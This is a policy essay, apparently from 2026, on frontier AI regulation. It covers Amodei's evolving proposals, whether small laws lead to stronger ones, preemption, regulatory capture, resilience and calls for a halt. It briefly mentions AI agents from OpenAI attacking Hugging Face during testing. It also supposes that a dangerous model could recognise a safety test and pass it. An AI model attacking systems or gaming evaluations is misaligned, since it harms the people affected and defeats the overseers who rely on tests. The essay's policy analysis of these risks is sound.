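Anthropic's CEO made the 2025 proposal in a newspaper article opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* summarises the article. Quartz reported that in January 2026 he still favoured incremental laws and warned that clumsy overreach would lead to "safety theater".

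In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gives two reasons for having asked for so little. The first was political. He writes that the transparency laws and export controls that safety advocates had supported "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." The second was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have missed the most important ones. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own policy. He writes that if a company gives itself a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95 percent of its effort.

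The early proposals were a compromise only if they were kept small for political reasons. If nobody knew enough to write a good testing law in 2024, a transparency law was the right policy at the time, and the reason for keeping it small disappears as people learn more. Amodei argues that this reason no longer applies. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He also expects that some models may later resemble nuclear materials and need even stricter rules.

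By September, his position had hardened further. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* attributes this to the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with bad aims could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even one or two extra years for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

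His November essay turned this into five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that developers would have to assess risks when they began training a new frontier model, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Developers could not use a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could block the training of models whose abilities had passed set thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he did not propose values for the thresholds.

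Even the shorter wait would seriously constrain labs. A lab that finished a model every eight weeks (56 days) would have trained the next one before it could use the last one for research. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

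In about eighteen months, Amodei went from asking companies to publish their methods to asking governments to control how fast companies can use new models to build better ones. A five-year campaign based on his 2025 view of what was feasible would already be out of date. But none of his stronger requests has become law, and the bill Anthropic circulated in October was narrower than what he had asked for in June. Anthropic was also a leading lab preparing to sell shares to the public, so its chief executive's proposals are weak evidence of what companies in a weaker position would accept.

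Pressure for more than disclosure has also come from staff. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories asked for tools to be developed, which suggests that governments could not yet enforce a slower pace even if they voted for one. Two months later, the chief executives of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call.

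### Whether small laws lead to larger ones

Supporters of small laws hope that each one makes the next easier to pass. Politicians could learn from test results and incident reports about dangers they would otherwise have missed, and a legislator who has voted for one law may find it easier to vote for another. Sceptics expect legislators who have passed one law to feel that they have dealt with the subject. They also fear that a small law would falsely reassure the public, which was one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models.

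Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of the hopeful theory, known as the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked householders in California to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, someone else asked them to put a large, ugly one on their front lawn. About three-quarters agreed, compared with about one in six of those asked only about the large sign. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues combined fifteen years of research and found mixed evidence. In some studies, the first request made people less likely to agree to the second. These experiments are also a poor guide to legislatures, whose members change at elections and hear from lobbyists between votes.

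The history of AI laws is mixed too. Illinois copied much of California's law and added audits, which fits the hopeful theory. Colorado, by contrast, passed a broad AI law in 2024, and in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement that, according to the privacy group EPIC, removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). CSIS sees a possible "lock-in effect" in the final version of SB 53. Once California had settled on a modest law, bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. None of these cases shows what would have happened without the earlier law.

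American drug regulation began with a weak law, and a stronger one took 32 years and a disaster. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly punished false labels and did not require anyone to test a medicine. In 1937, a company sold a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Inspectors provided under the 1906 law recovered most of the poison, but they could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Someone who worries about human extinction cannot count on learning from a disaster in this way.

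A federal law can also block stronger rules directly by preempting, or overriding, state laws. States have so far found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. Bullock therefore warned that the June draft's three-year freeze could lock in a good but ultimately inadequate 2026 framework by blocking the stronger state laws he expected from 2027 to 2029. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of such a freeze in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

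The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state law to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that nothing in the text ties the override to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, states might still be unable to replace them. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. The bill gives officials 180 days just to write the main rules.

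The technology industry argues that federal law should preempt state AI laws because companies need one set of rules. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Few of those bills concern frontier safety, so the estimate is of little use for judging the cost of letting states regulate a handful of labs.

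Trahan's rewrite would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. This would remove most of the legal reason to fear a small federal law, but not the risk of fatigue. Courts would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

### How much crowding out is acceptable

A calculation shows how much a small policy could reduce the chance of a strong one and still be worth passing. Let *s* be the share of the risk that the small policy removes, and *S* the share that the strong policy would remove. Let *p* be the chance of getting the strong policy if the small one fails, and *d* the amount by which passing the small one lowers that chance.

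Without the small policy, the expected reduction in risk is *pS*. With it, the expected reduction is (*p* − *d*)*S* + (1 − *p* + *d*)*s*, because the small policy still applies if the strong one never arrives. The small policy is worth passing if

*d* < (1 − *p*) × *s* / (*S* − *s*)

Suppose the small policy removes 10 percent of the risk and the strong one 50 percent. If the strong policy has a 30 percent chance of passing, the small one is worth passing unless it cuts that chance by more than 17.5 percentage points. If the strong policy has a 60 percent chance, the limit is 10 points. This calculation leaves out timing, which favours the small policy if it takes effect sooner.

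These figures are invented, but they show how the second and third premises depend on each other. In 2025, stronger laws had almost no chance of passing, so supporters of SB 53 had little to lose from fatigue. The events of 2026 probably improved those chances, so supporters of the same small law would now need better evidence that it does not hinder stronger ones.

### Which institutions a small law builds

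Bullock makes the best case for the fourth premise. He thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Only the federal government has the money, expertise and legal authority to respond, and it cannot build a competent regulator within months. It should therefore start now, before anyone knows exactly what the regulator will have to do. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Its predecessor could receive at most $10 million in 2024.

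Not every small law builds this capacity. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the developer pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, as he also expects under Anthropic's October draft. Illinois may therefore create a market of lenient auditors who would later oppose stricter standards. Rep. Trahan's office notes that under the FRONTIER Act, a congressional watchdog would report every year on how independent the licensed auditors were from the AI industry.

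Some of the transparency rules in the June federal draft came almost word for word from SB 53, a state law. Trahan is adding rules on recursive self-improvement to a structure that already includes audits and incident reports. Adding a subject to an existing audit is easier than creating the audit and the auditors at the same time.

The laws have been less useful as a source of evidence. Amodei had hoped that transparency would reveal which risks needed stricter rules. But the two events that most changed opinion in 2026 were the arrival of Mythos, whose abilities Anthropic itself announced, and the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

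A new agency may also achieve very little if its leaders don't care about its work. The June draft would have put the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in charge of the department that writes the rules, and he has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. Bullock accepts this but still thinks it is worth having the legal powers ready in case political pressure grows.

### Waiting for proof of added risk

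Some critics would impose no duties until someone shows that a model makes an attack easier than existing tools do. Good evidence supports them. In the large laboratory trial of 2025, novices with AI models did no better than those with only the internet. Weaker models could also reproduce the technique that led the government to restrict Fable 5. Amodei himself concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that rules written too early can be burdensome and useless.

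The best reply is that people get this proof by testing. Uplift trials make the comparison these critics want, and only the developer can provide early access to the model. Waiting for outsiders to run the tests can also take too long, as it did with the 2025 trial. A policy that requires only testing until a result is bad already delays the expensive duties until there is proof. The objection is much stronger against rules that apply regardless of test results, such as a fixed wait between model generations.

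### Regulatory capture

Others see the proposals as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that in his November plan Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam adds that when rules are designed for labs with large legal teams, those labs get to write the rules and then shut out competitors. Anthropic had also promised substantial funding to promote its June proposals for a law covering its own industry.

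Size thresholds partly solve this problem, because none of the main proposals would require anything of a video start-up. They help less when a challenger grows. In the earlier example, full tests of every model would cost a company with $500 million in revenue more than a tenth of that revenue, but would have little effect on a much larger rival. Governments could pay for newly covered companies' tests or require fewer full tests from them.

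The legislative record suggests that companies have mostly used their influence to weaken rules. Industry opposition helped remove outside audits from the New York and California bills. That is a reason for officials, rather than developers, to choose the tests and pass marks. It is also a reason to publish the pass marks and let courts review decisions to block a model, which would limit the power of the officials Le Pogam distrusts.

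### Resilience instead of model tests

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. The same marketing email can be harmless or part of a scam, depending on whether the sender adds a link to a fake bank, and the request to the model doesn't show which it will be. Tests of the model alone will therefore miss much of the harm, and a model that refused every request open to misuse would be useless. They concluded that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers.

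In November 2026, the two wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends mostly on how people and organisations adapt. They consider societal resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and accidents, the most neglected protection. Its great advantage over model tests is that it also protects people from models that a narrow testing law would not cover, such as those from small or foreign firms.

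This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but it fits some dangers better than others. When agents attacked Hugging Face, their developer was still testing them, so customers' decisions and email filters played no part. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its June framework, says that its resilience plans are less developed for loss of control and automated research than for biology and cybersecurity. Tests can also show which protection to build first. A legislator can vote for both tests and protections, since stockpiling masks and testing models need different people and only the masks need a large budget.

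### Calls for a halt

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence, as MIRI's proposed treaty would, have the most fundamental objection. A model capable of killing everyone could probably also recognise a test and pass it, so tests are least reliable for the danger that matters most. If such a model may arrive within a few years, campaigners who work on audit rules lose time they need to build support for a halt. Labs could also answer demands to stop by pointing out that they comply with the law.

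Mowshowitz shares some of these doubts. Amodei's position depends on the belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei holds this belief or how he would find out that it was wrong. Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz reads this as an argument against a pause that leaves China out, and he wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable.

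Such a pause had little official support in September 2026. Trump had refused even a slowdown, and Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

The best reply to supporters of a halt is that governments would need much of what smaller policies build in order to enforce one. They would need to know who is training large models, and they would need inspectors inside the labs and the legal power to stop a training run. A campaign group also loses very little by publicly supporting a small bill when no stronger bill is competing with it.

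The strength of this reply depends on what the small policy contains. Suppose someone thinks a small policy would remove 1 percent of the risk of extinction, a halt would remove 90 percent, and the chance of a halt is 10 percent. By the earlier formula, the small policy is worth passing only if it lowers the chance of a halt by less than about one percentage point. The evidence on fatigue is far too weak to rule out a drop that large, or an equally large rise. Someone with these beliefs has little reason to support a law that only makes labs publish documents, but much better reason to support one that registers large training runs, puts inspectors inside labs and lets a regulator stop training, because a government would need all three to enforce a halt.
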